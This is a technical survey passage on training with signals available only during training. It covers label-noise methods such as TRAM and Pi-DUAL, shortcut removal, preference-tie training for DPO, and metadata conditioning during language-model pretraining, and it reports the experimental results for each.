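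The selective signal did not always perform best either. On a less noisy version of ImageNet-PI, it gave 66.8% accuracy, compared with 68.3% for ordinary training and 69.7% for TRAM with the real metadata. Its advantage did not carry over to low noise, although Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues write that all their findings do.

The accuracies in the table were measured with early stopping, a common defence against memorization. After each pass through the data, the researchers checked the model on held-out images, which also had noisy labels, and kept the version that did best. When they trained to the end on CIFAR-10H, ordinary training fell from 55.0% to 42.6%, and TRAM with real annotator data fell from 64.9% to 59.2%. TRAM with the selective signal rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, so early stopping had lowered its accuracy. A network trained on correct labels reached 88.4%. The gaps between the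 three methods widened, which fits the memorization account, because longer training gives a network more opportunity to memorize individual wrong labels.

On CIFAR-10H, enlarging the extractor beyond a certain point lowered test accuracy and made the plain head fit more of the wrong labels. Enlarging the signal head had the opposite effect.

Building the selective signal requires already knowing which labels are wrong, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues instead added a random vector, different for every image, to the annotator data. A network can memorize any label from such a vector, but it can often learn the correct ones more easily from the images, because the same patterns recur across many of them. Wrong labels have no such pattern, so the network can memorize them as easily from the vector as from the image. Accuracy rose from 64.9% to 66.8% on CIFAR-10H and from 80.5% to 83.9% on CIFAR-10N.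 The researchers also tuned the size of the signal head and the weight on the plain head's loss for these runs, so the random vector may not account for the whole gain. With another type of output layer, adding random vectors lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10H from 67.7% to 56.5%. They guess that the network had started to memorize the correct labels from the vectors too.

### TRAM with zeros

Provodin and colleagues object that TRAM's gains may have nothing to do with the signal. They returned to an artificial test in which Collier and colleagues had generated 2,500 examples from

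y = (1 − a) sin(2πx) + av + noise.

Here *a* is 1 for a random 30% of the examples, and *v* is a random number between −1 and 1. The average of *y* for a given *x* is 0.7 sin(2πx). After ten passes through the data, features learned with access to *a* allowed an almost perfect fit to this curve, while features learned without it did not.

TRAM performed just as well when Provodin and colleagues replaced *a* with zeros throughout, and an ordinary network matched it after longer training. They attribute TRAM's early lead to the extra hidden layer in its signal head. Both models ended at the average. Even a perfect fit to that average has a mean squared error of 0.045 against the noise-free curve sin(2πx), because the two differ by 0.3 sin(2πx) and the square of a sine averages one half.

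This is good evidence that TRAM can learn faster without using the signal. It is little evidence about memorization, because the networks had little chance to memorize. The input is a single number, the networks are small, and after long training both fit the smooth average instead of the individual errors. On CIFAR-10H, by contrast, ordinary training lost more than 12 points when it ran to the end.

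The CIFAR-10H experiment has a different weakness, which is that part of TRAM's improvement could come from its architecture. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 64.9%, but the baseline was a network with no signal head. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did not include a run with zeros as the signal, which would have separated the effect of the architecture from that of the signal. The content of the signal clearly matters, though, because accuracy ranged from 38.3% to 67.8% across TRAM runs that used the same method with different signals.

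Other results suggest that the architecture does not explain most of the gain. On CIFAR-10N, where the signal was nearly useless, TRAM did no better than ordinary training, even though it still had its signal head. In Collier and colleagues' ImageNet test, ordinary training reached 71.7% accuracy and TRAM reached 72.5%. TRAM's accuracy fell to 72.0% when the annotator models' confidence was removed from the signal, leaving only their identities. Unless the identities lowered accuracy, the architecture accounts for at most 0.3 of the 0.8 points gained.

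Provodin and colleagues also tried TRAM on the four real datasets they had used to test distillation. It didn't help on three, and it reduced accuracy from 69.1% to 66.5% on the fourth, the smoking and drinking dataset. In these datasets, *a* contains additional facts about each case, such as a shopper's clicks, rather than information about who supplied the label. The results are evidence against the claim that any predictive training-only signal will help. They don't test whether a signal that identifies bad labels can protect the features, because *a* doesn't identify them here.

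### Keeping wrong labels away from the main network

In TRAM, the plain head's loss still includes the wrong labels. Wang, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *Pi-DUAL*, removed that loss and combined two networks during training:

h(x, a) = [1 − γ(a)] f(x) + γ(a) ε(a).

The prediction network f receives only *x*, and the noise network ε receives only *a*. A third network computes a gate γ(*a*) between 0 and 1. Every gradient that reaches f is multiplied by 1 − γ(*a*), so if the gate is near 1 for the coin-flipper and near 0 for the careful annotator, f learns almost entirely from the careful one. After training, only f is used. It can then output 0.9 for the blurry photograph, whereas training would push TRAM's plain head toward 0.78.

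Wang and colleagues report beating the previous best results by 4.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10H and 6.8 on the high-noise ImageNet-PI. Where the signal was weak or absent, their method did about as well as earlier ones. The design assumes that mistakes depend only on *a*. If careful people mislabel a picture because it is blurred, the cause is in *x*, and a gate that receives only *a* may miss it.

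In *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) use a small test to isolate the effect of the signal's quality. They placed 50 training points in a plane, divided into two classes by a circle, and corrupted labels near the circle. The signal was a noisy measurement of each point's distance from the circle. Their model divides its score for a training point by a number q, which is larger for points near the circle, so that doubtful labels carry less weight. If a wrong label contradicts a score of 2, the penalty is 3.8 with q = 1 but only 1.8 with q = 2. The gain in accuracy shrank toward zero as they made the distance measurement noisier, and a change of architecture could not explain that decline. But they fixed the rule for discounting labels in advance, so the test does not show that a network would learn such a rule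 by itself.

### When the signal overlaps with the features

A version of the starvation problem occurs in search engines. People click on high-ranked results partly because of their position, so developers often train one network on position and another on content, adding the two outputs to predict clicks. They then rank results with the content network alone. *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models* (2024) recounts an earlier argument that if the old search engine already put relevant results at the top, position predicts relevance and can become a shortcut, leaving the content network less to learn.

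Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, show that correlation alone does not necessarily cause this. Suppose result A always appears at rank 1 with a total score of 3, and result B always appears at rank 2 with a total score of 1. The clicks fit content scores of 3 and 1 with no position effect, but they also fit content scores of 0 and 2 with position scores of 3 and −1, which would rank B above A. Showing B at rank 1 some of the time would distinguish the two explanations. Having different results with similar content at different ranks can serve the same purpose.

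Hager and colleagues recovered the true effect of position, even from a strong search engine's data, when there was enough overlap and the model could represent the simulated clicks exactly. The estimates were biased when the model was wrong or lacked features that the old search engine had used, and less random rankings made the bias worse. So a signal that correlates with the good labels is most dangerous when the data do not separate it from *x*, or when the model cannot express how the two combine.

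### Memorized text in language models

*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) applies a similar idea to text that language models see many times in training and memorize. Each repeated passage has an identifier that activates a particular set of neurons whenever the passage appears, while the remaining neurons learn from all the text. What these shared neurons memorize about one passage tends to fade as the model trains on others. The passage's own neurons are inactive during that training, so they keep what they have learned. Like the random vectors in TRAM, the identifier gives the network a separate place to store facts about a single example.

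The experiments used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Removing the dedicated neurons after training closed more than half of the loss gap between repeated and unseen passages. The loss on unseen text matched that of standard training, so the shared neurons had still learned general patterns from the repeated passages.

A stricter separation did worse. When Ghosal and colleagues let repeated passages update only the memorization neurons, and all other text update only the general neurons, the model learned more slowly because the general neurons were not trained on the repeated text. Removing the memorization neurons also raised the loss on unseen text, by more as training went on. Although the two groups were updated separately, both contributed to every prediction during training, and the general neurons had adapted to the presence of the memorization neurons.

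## Labels that tell a model which feature not to rely on

Training data can contain a misleading pattern even when every label is correct. The usual example is a set of photographs in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the target in training but not reliably in use. A shortcut label records the value of such a feature for each training example. Here *x* is the photograph, *y* is the type of bird and *a*, the shortcut label, is the type of background. The model never receives *a* as an input, so it cannot use *a* to account for part of the labels. Developers use *a* to weight the training examples or to penalize the network for depending on the background.

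### Making the background uninformative

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, do both. They first give each example the weight

u(y, a) = P(y) P(a) / P(y, a),

which is the share of such examples there would be if bird and background were independent, divided by their actual share. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs, half of each type of bird, and the background matches the bird in 90% of them. Each of the two matching combinations has 450 photographs and each mismatching one has 50. Independence would put a quarter of the photographs in each combination, so the weight is 0.25/0.45 = 0.556 for a matching photograph and 0.25/0.05 = 5 for a mismatching one. Every combination then has a total weight of 250, and the background no longer predicts the bird.

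The drawback is that a few photographs receive much of the total weight. By a standard formula, (Σu)²/Σu², averages over the 1,000 weighted photographs are about as precise as averages over 360 unweighted ones. If the background matched 99% of the time, the figure would be about 40, and if it always matched, there would be no mismatching photographs to weight.

Makar and colleagues add a penalty to reduce this loss of precision. Their network turns the photograph into a representation φ(x) and then classifies the representation. The penalty compares the representations of water photographs with those of land photographs, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This is the largest gap between the two groups' averages that any function in a chosen set can produce. With a rich enough set, it is zero only if the representations have the same distribution in both groups. Training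 minimizes

Σ uᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + c · MMD²,

where ℓ is the usual loss and c sets the strength of the penalty.

The MMD penalty also needs the weights. A perfect representation would be 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds, whatever the background. In the raw data, it would average 0.9 over water photographs and 0.1 over land photographs, so an unweighted penalty would push the network to discard information about the bird. With the weights, both averages are 0.5 and the penalty is zero.

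Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) uses the same labels differently. It sorts the examples into the four combinations of bird and background and minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.1 on photographs where bird and background match and 0.5 on those where they don't, while model B has a loss of 0.35 on both. If 90% of the training photographs match, ordinary training favors A, with an average loss of 0.14 against 0.35. Reweighting the two kinds of photograph equally also favors A, with 0.30 against 0.35. Group DRO favors B, because A's worst group has a loss of 0.5.

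Makar and colleagues ran 20 simulations with pictures of gulls and warblers pasted onto backgrounds that matched the bird 90% of the time. The weighted penalty did better than weighting alone, especially when the test data differed most from the training data. It helped even when bird and background were unrelated in training, because it left the network fewer irrelevant features to fit. They also trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They removed women without pneumonia until 90% of the women had it and 90% of the men did not, which made sex a shortcut. The scores below give the chance that the network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, averaged over five runs.

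| Method | Sex predicts pneumonia, as in training | Sex does not predict pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The ordinary network is a poor baseline. With 30% of the patients ill, predicting from sex alone would score 0.86 in the left-hand column, so a network that exploited the shortcut should have done much better than the ordinary network's 0.71. The improvement over weights alone, from 0.69 to 0.75, is a fairer measure of what the penalty adds.

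### Wrong and missing shortcut labels

Mistakes in the shortcut labels weaken the correction quickly. Suppose an annotator records the wrong background for a random 10% of the 1,000 bird photographs. Then 180 photographs appear mismatched, but 90 of them actually match. All 180 get the larger weight, now 2.8, and the true background still matches the bird in 74% of the weighted data. With errors in 1% of the background labels, the rate in Makar and colleagues' bird test, it matches in 54%.

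A second shortcut can remain even when the labels for the first are perfect. Suppose a small black square appears in 90% of the waterbird photographs and 10% of the landbird ones, regardless of the background, and nobody has labeled it. The weights depend only on the bird and the background, so the square still matches the bird 90% of the time after weighting. If the square appeared exactly when the background was water, the same weights would remove both shortcuts.

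*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) proposes editing the text when the model is in use. For instance, if a classifier predicts people's occupations from their biographies, a language model can rewrite the names and pronouns that reveal gender and leave the rest unchanged. This too requires knowing the shortcut and its possible values.

### When nobody knows the shortcut

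It is tempting to let an algorithm find the shortcut by itself. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that pooled inputs and labels are not enough for this, however many there are. In their example, two yes-or-no features predict the label, X₁ with 75% accuracy and X₂ with 85%, and the data come in equal parts from two places. There are two possible explanations:

- X₁ is 75% accurate in both places, while X₂ is 80% accurate in one and 90% in the other.
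- X₂ is 85% accurate in both places, while X₁ is 80% accurate in one and 70% in the other.

In both cases, both features are right in 63.75% of the pooled examples, only X₁ in 11.25%, only X₂ in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data will therefore learn the same model, although the stable feature is X₁ in one case and X₂ in the other. A record of where each example came from would distinguish the two cases.

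Lin and colleagues tested this with red and green handwritten digits. In one dataset, shape was the stable feature and color was the shortcut, and in the other the roles were reversed. The shortcut agreed with the label in only 10% of test examples.

| Method | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, color stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which guesses the places from a first model's behavior | 67.2% | 17.8% |
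| LfF, which emphasizes examples that a first model gets wrong | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM, which uses the recorded places | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every place. Each method without a record of the places failed on one of the datasets, because its built-in tendency suits only one of them.

The extra information doesn't have to name the shortcut. Lin and colleagues' own method divides the data using whatever else is on record, such as time or location. Once the stable features are known, this record must add nothing about the label, which rules out using the label itself. For every shortcut, some way of dividing the data by the record must also change how well the shortcut predicts the label.

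They applied the method to photographs of celebrities, where the task was to detect smiling and gender was the shortcut. Without gender labels, accuracy on the worst test distribution was 47.6% with ordinary training, 63.5% when the method used four other recorded attributes and 67.3% when it used seven. With gender labels, IRM reached 75.0% and group DRO reached 58.1%. One of the seven attributes was high cheekbones, which smiling tends to produce, so this record may not meet the first condition.

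### Marking what should matter

Developers who cannot list the shortcuts may still be able to mark the relevant part of the input. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Learning Using Privileged Information* (Breitholtz, Matsson and Johansson, 2024) studies models that must work in a new setting with no labels. The training-only signal *a* is a list of attributes or an outlined region of the image, and it is available from both the original setting and the new one. One network learns to predict *a* from the input *x*, and another learns to predict the label *y* from *a*. In use, the second network takes the first network's prediction as its input.

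They prove that this can give the best possible predictions in the new setting even if its images look nothing like the old ones. The proof assumes that *a* contains everything in the image that is relevant to *y*, that *a* has the same relation to *y* in both settings, and that every value of *a* in the new setting also occurred in the old one.

A test built to fit these assumptions used handwritten digits from 0 to 4 placed on photographs. As the link between digit and background in the training data grew stronger, models trained the ordinary way did steadily worse on new backgrounds. When the background identified the digit perfectly, they did no better than guessing. The model trained with boxes around the digits was unaffected.

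The gains on natural images were smaller. In a test that moved from indoor to outdoor photographs of people and animals, ordinary training gave a ranking score of 63.0, where 50 is chance. Outlines from the indoor images raised the score to 65.9, and outlines from both settings raised it to 68.2. A model trained on labelled outdoor images scored 69.0. On X-rays from a second source, outlines raised the score for an enlarged heart from 61 to 72 but hardly changed the scores for two other conditions. Ordinary training matched the result for enlarged hearts when it had many more labelled images, so the outlines mainly reduced the amount of data needed.

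Predicted attributes may leak other information from a picture. In one test, models trained on labelled photographs of people without hats had to predict the recorded gender of celebrities wearing hats. Using seven attributes, such as baldness and heavy makeup, raised accuracy from 78.4% to 80.3%, with overlapping confidence intervals, but the best model given only the true attributes reached 65%. The predicted attributes are graded scores, which probably carried other information from the picture, and they could carry a shortcut in the same way.

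Zapzalka and Makar (2026), in *Teaching Invariance Using Privileged Mediation Information*, use distillation instead. In their method, TIPMI, the teacher receives only the relevant part of the input, such as the bird cut out of its background, and the student learns to match the teacher's output when given the whole photograph. Distillation usually leaves the student's ideal output unchanged when the teacher receives both *x* and *a*, but it can change here because the teacher doesn't receive the background. For example, if a bird's appearance alone makes it 75% likely to be a waterbird, the teacher predicts 75% whatever the background. If the background matches the type of bird 90% of the time and is otherwise unrelated to the bird's appearance, ordinary training would instead move the prediction toward 96% for a water background and 25% for a land background.

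In a 2024 version of the work, Zapzalka and Makar tested shortcuts that matched the class in every training example. Group DRO did no better than a standard network in any of three tests, because the groups in which the shortcut and the class disagreed had no training examples. TIPMI did better than the standard network on birds and knee X-rays whenever the correlation changed. For food reviews, the teacher received only a short summary, which probably left out some relevant information. The student did better on most test distributions but worse on those close to the training data.

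When the background perfectly predicts the label in training, TIPMI depends on the teacher's predictions being uncertain for some birds. If they were all certain, the student could match them from the background alone. This may be why it helped to use several teachers, each labelling only examples it had not trained on. Without that precaution, a large teacher can memorize the labels and become overconfident, and TIPMI did much worse on birds and reviews. The precaution made no difference for the knee X-rays, where the teacher was a small network.

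### Training on ties

Developers often train language models on pairs of responses labeled with the one people preferred. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* treats length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as shortcuts in such data, because they correlate with what people prefer. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyzes Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common training method that makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

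In their simplified model, a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, some of which determine its quality while others are spurious. As long as differences in score stay small, the weights θ that DPO reaches with unlimited data satisfy

Σθ = (2/β) μ.

Here θ is measured relative to the starting model, and μ is the average difference in features between the preferred and the rejected response. The matrix Σ contains the average squares and products of those differences, and β controls how close the model stays to the starting model.

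In an example with one quality feature and one spurious feature, β is 1, each feature has an average square of 1, and their average product is 0.5. If preferred responses are higher by 0.1 on quality and by 0.08 on the spurious feature, the weights are 0.16 for quality and 0.08 for the spurious feature. More pairs from the same source would only make the estimates of these weights more precise.

Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero when the spurious feature differs on average between preferred and rejected responses, or correlates with quality. In the example, the weight is zero only if the average spurious difference is exactly 0.05, the amount that the correlation with quality accounts for. Unlimited data give exactly this value if people's choices follow the statistical model behind DPO and depend only on quality features that the trained model can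 represent. So the result applies when a spurious feature helps predict people's choices even after the model has accounted for the quality features, for example because it correlates with an aspect of quality that the model cannot observe.

The proposed remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, and to pick the winner of each at random. DPO's average loss on such a pair is lowest when both responses have the same score. Because the responses are equal in quality, only the spurious weights need to shrink to make the scores equal. If ties make up a quarter of the data in the example and their average squared spurious difference is 1, the spurious weight falls from 0.08 to 0.055 and the quality weight rises slightly to 0.17. If the average squared difference is 5, the spurious weight falls to 0.025 and the quality weight rises slightly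 to 0.19.

Moya and colleagues tested this by having Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but in training the better hotel also tended to have a certain building age, chain tier and lobby size.

| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
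| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

A model that ignored the irrelevant details should do about equally well on all three tests, unless some contain harder choices. Ties therefore probably did not completely remove the model's reliance on those details.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) found that ties are most useful when the model trained without ties most strongly prefers one response. On a similar hotel task with the correlation reversed, 500 such ties gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. When the shortcut was the number of emojis, accuracy was 68.4% and 59.3%, respectively. In a simpler simulation, some individual ties increased reliance on spurious features.

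Ties can weaken a shortcut even if nobody has identified it, as long as some of the tied pairs differ in it. But someone has to judge that the two responses in each pair are equally good. If a judge rates a polished but weaker answer as equal to a plain but better one, that tie trains the model to treat polish as a substitute for quality. The hotel experiments avoid this problem because the researchers defined each hotel's quality themselves. It is still unclear how to build reliable ties from natural data.

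### Which feature a classifier uses

When the data do not separate two features, it is still possible to predict which one a model will use. In 2026, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to distinguish Spanish code from English prose and then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. It classified them by language. The researchers repeated the experiment with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and gave each feature a strength *s*, fitted so that

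average log-odds in favor of feature A's answer ≈ s(A) − s(B).

If A had a strength of 8 and B of 3, for example, the odds would favor A's answer by e⁵, or about 148 to 1. Strengths fitted to all pairs but one predicted the winner of the remaining pair 92.4% of the time. Language and leetspeak, in which digits replace letters, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies may therefore learn a stronger feature instead, if the lies in its training data share one.

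A single number per feature does not fully explain which feature the model learns to use. The model learned to classify by mood when confident texts were happy and hedged texts were sad, but by confidence when the pairing was reversed. The researchers left most of the coding to AI. They thought their overall account was about 80% likely to be right, but expected at least one of their conclusions to be wrong.

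They also tried to steer the model toward the weaker feature. When they added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, the model answered correctly on the other combination in 69% of pairs. This method consistently failed when the difference in strength was more than about 12.7. Describing the intended feature in the prompt also moved the fine-tuned model toward it in most cases, but had little effect on probes trained on the model's activations.

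## Source and topic metadata in pretraining

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from billions or trillions of tokens of text. Most of this text comes from the web, so developers usually know each document's URL, and they can use a classifier to add a topic or a quality score. In metadata conditioning, developers put one of these labels before each document during pretraining and omit it when the model is used. Here *x* is the text so far, *a* is the label and *y* is the next token.

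Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the effect with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label, the model has to infer the source from the text so far:

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x, a) p(a|x),

where the sum runs over the two sources. Suppose that a slang word has a 20% chance of coming next on Reddit and a 2% chance on Wikipedia. If the sources are equally likely, the best prediction without a label is 11%, whereas a label makes it 20% or 2%. Once the text is casual enough to make Reddit 99% likely, the prediction without a label is 19.8%, and the label adds almost nothing. Labels of this kind are therefore most informative near the start of a document.

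### The MeCo recipe

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". For the first 90% of training, the domain name of each document's source website appears before the document. The loss counts only the document's tokens, so the model does not learn to predict domain names. For the last 10%, the cooldown, documents appear without domain names.

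They trained models with 1.6 billion parameters and averaged their scores on ten benchmarks, with five worked examples in each prompt and no address.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, 160 billion tokens | 55.7 |
| Ordinary, 240 billion tokens | 56.7 |
| MeCo, 160 billion tokens | 56.7 |
| 90% with addresses and 10% without, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| Addresses throughout, no cooldown | 50.3 |

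Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to match MeCo's score, so MeCo saved a third of the data. The intermediate results suggest a slightly smaller saving, since MeCo passed ordinary training's final score of 55.7 between 112 and 128 billion tokens. MeCo also raised the score by 1.1 and 0.8 points with two other collections of web text, and by 0.6 points with larger models of both 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

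The gain at 600 million parameters was only 0.2 points, which could be noise, since Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last 10% of ordinary training on different text and found a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Those runs shared the first 90% of their training, so the variation between fully separate runs is probably larger.

Skipping the cooldown, so that the model never saw a document without an address, lowered the score by more than five points compared with ordinary training. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 64.8% to 37.2%, but accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell by only 1.4 points, and the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose. A cooldown of 20% worked about as well as one of 10%, but 30% was slightly worse.

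The words in the address did not matter. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with its own random string, the score was still 56.7. Apparently the model needs only a marker of which documents belong together. Keeping just the ending of the domain name, such as "org", grouped documents much more coarsely and gave a score of 56.2. Topics generated by another language model gave 56.6, but producing them took about as much computing time as the pretraining itself.

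Gao and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the gain. The model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, or the labels may help it organize what it learns even if it cannot tell which sources are useful. Their experiments do not distinguish between the two.

### A test with artificial grammars

It is hard to say exactly what a web address reveals about a document. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, avoided this problem by generating text from artificial grammars. Each text starts as a single symbol. In each of five rounds, the grammar replaces every symbol with two or three new ones, and the symbols produced in the fifth round are the text.

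Each round has two possible sets of replacement rules, and a coin flip for each text determines which set applies. For instance, a symbol S might become "0 1" or "1 1 0" under one set, and "0 0" or "1 0 1" under the other. A reader who has seen only the first 0 cannot tell which set produced it, but can tell from the next symbol. The five binary choices give 2⁵ = 32 grammars, and the metadata are those choices.

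Higuchi and colleagues compared models that received the first zero, one, three or five choices as metadata during training. Five positions before each text held either these choices or blank tokens. Half of the training texts had only blanks, so even the model with all five choices was partly trained without metadata. The loss was computed only on the text, and the main tests used only blanks.

When tested without metadata, all four models had almost the same loss at every position the researchers checked. The model trained without metadata had a loss of 0.8867 at position 5 and 0.7483 at position 50, compared with 0.8866 and 0.7479 for the one trained with all five choices. The loss was much lower when the researchers also supplied the metadata at test time.

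They then gave each model the beginning of a text, let it write the rest, and checked whether the result was grammatical. The table gives the share of grammatical texts by prompt length.

| Choices given in training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

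They also trained linear probes to predict the grammar choices from each model's activations. Using the first five tokens of the text, the probes did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five choices, but clearly better on the model trained with none. Most of this gap had closed by 50 or 100 tokens.

Higuchi and colleagues explain these results with the same formula as in the Wikipedia and Reddit example. To predict well without metadata, a model has to infer the source from the text, p(a|x), and predict the next token given that source, p(y|x, a). A model that is given the source in training learns the second task more easily but gets less practice at the first. This lack of practice does a lot of harm when the prompt is short but little when it is long, because the source is easy to infer from a long prompt.

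A different experiment supports the idea that models learn to do without a signal only if they sometimes need to. *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (2025) trained models on an artificial translation task with the phrasebook in the prompt. Randomly omitting 20% of the phrasebook's rules during training was enough for the models to translate perfectly later without it. But they learned only the rules whose omission had raised the training loss.

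The size of the fall, from 0.81 to 0.00, is harder to explain than its direction. The model with full metadata had blanks in half of its training texts, so it had less practice at inferring the source, but it still had some. Its loss also matched the ordinary model's at every position. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that worse inference of the source and better prediction given the source cancel out, but the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly at each position.

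The way the models generated completions may have magnified a small difference. With one-token prompts, the model trained with one choice scored 0.20 ± 0.40, which is what five runs would give if one was always right and four were always wrong. This suggests that the models always generated the most likely next token. If so, a slight change in the probabilities can alter every completion of a given prompt. The experiment is good evidence that metadata can hurt when prompts are short, but the size of the drop may be a poor measure of how much the model's predictions changed.

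The benefit with longer prompts was also limited to models trained with partial metadata. At 25 tokens, the models trained with one or three choices scored 6 to 7 points higher than the ordinary model, while the model trained with all five scored about the same as the ordinary model.

### Which labels speed up training

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared different kinds of label by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, with labels added to a random 90% of the text. Models given full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark score that ordinary training reached with 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels gave no speed-up, and adding quality scores to the addresses cancelled the benefit.

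The 40% saving corresponds to a modest gain in the final score, from 46.7 to 47.8. Benchmark scores rise slowly late in training, so gaining one point can require much more text.

The gain appeared only when the prompt contained five worked examples. Without examples, the model trained with addresses scored 46.9 and the one trained ordinarily scored 46.7. Fan and colleagues take this as confirmation that metadata helps only with longer prompts. The result fits the grammar study, but worked examples also show the model what kind of answer to give, so prompt length may not be the whole explanation.

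They could not reproduce MeCo's gain. In their setup the recipe scored 46.7, the same as ordinary training, although mixing in addresses throughout training did help. They mention differences in data, models and evaluation software as possible reasons.

A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), kept the same setup, added finer labels, and also tried placing labels after the text. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks. The model with ordinary training scored 46.7.

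| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five blank tokens, the same five for every document | 47.1 | – |

Models trained with finer quality scores before the text matched ordinary training after 60 billion tokens, and those trained with finer topic labels did so after 80 billion. The finer and coarser quality scores come from the same classifier and differ only in rounding, so the extra detail is a plausible reason for the gain. The topic labels are harder to compare because a different model wrote the finer ones.

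But the blank tokens also helped, although they contain no information about the document. They improved results by 0.4 points, compared with 0.6 for two-digit quality scores. Like the version of TRAM that received only zeros, this control suggests that part of the gain does not come from the content of the signal. Fan and colleagues offer another interpretation: the model's attention to the blank tokens varied with document quality, so it may have learned to use them to track quality without being given scores.

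Differences this small are uncertain. The researchers averaged three runs for each label that beat ordinary training, but the score for ordinary training is the same as in the first study and apparently comes from a single run.

When a label comes after the text, the model has to predict it, which encourages the model to represent the document's topic or quality as it reads. Because the model reads from left to right, it can't use the label to predict the document, so it doesn't learn to depend on an input that will be missing in use. The best labels in this position matched ordinary training with 80 billion tokens. Two-digit quality scores placed here did little for benchmark results, even though the model predicted them very accurately. Fan and colleagues suspect that the model devoted too much of its learning to predicting the scores.

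They also tested parts of the address separately. The website's name alone gave 47.2 and the page's path 46.9, both below the 47.7 for the full address. The opening characters that almost all web addresses share gave 46.6, no better than ordinary training, although the model directed much of its attention to them. The path often contains words from the page, which the model can copy when it predicts the text. This copying accounts for part of the drop in training loss, so a lower loss with addresses present does not show that the model has learned more.

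Li, Cai and Shen (2026), in *KoCo*, report results that complicate the rule that finer labels are better. They labelled documents by type of source, type of content and how quickly the information goes out of date. This gives 440 possible combinations, fewer than the 576 that had brought no speed-up, but they report about 30% faster learning in models with 300 million and 600 million parameters.

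They also continued training a finished MeCo model on 8 billion more tokens. Its average score, measured without labels, rose from 52.4 to 53.5 if the new text had labels and fell to 51.6 if it didn't. Li and colleagues conclude that the three labels complement one another, but leaving out any one of them lowered the average by less than 0.2 points, which suggests that the labels largely overlap.

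Developers have also adopted metadata at a much larger scale. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Step 3.5 Flash*, describe a model with 196 billion parameters whose training documents began with their content type, language, domain and source. At first the model learned to predict these labels too, but after about 3.8 trillion tokens the developers excluded them from the loss. The controlled pretraining comparisons in the appendix test the model's attention design, so they do not show how much the labels contributed. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) describes a similar scheme that also gives each document's date and credibility.

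### What the model conditions on

Faster learning does not show which features a model relies on. Two models can reach the same score using different features of the prompt, and one model can learn the same things sooner than another. Several of these studies tested what a model conditions on by changing only the label.

Gao and colleagues put different web addresses before the same benchmark questions, without worked examples. On CommonsenseQA, a MeCo model answered 60.9% correctly after the address of a trivia site, 53.6% after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 54.7% with no address. The model still conditioned on addresses after its cooldown, the last stage of training, which had taught it to work without them. Invented addresses that suited the task also raised the average over ten benchmarks, by 0.5 points for MeCo and 0.1 for an ordinary model.

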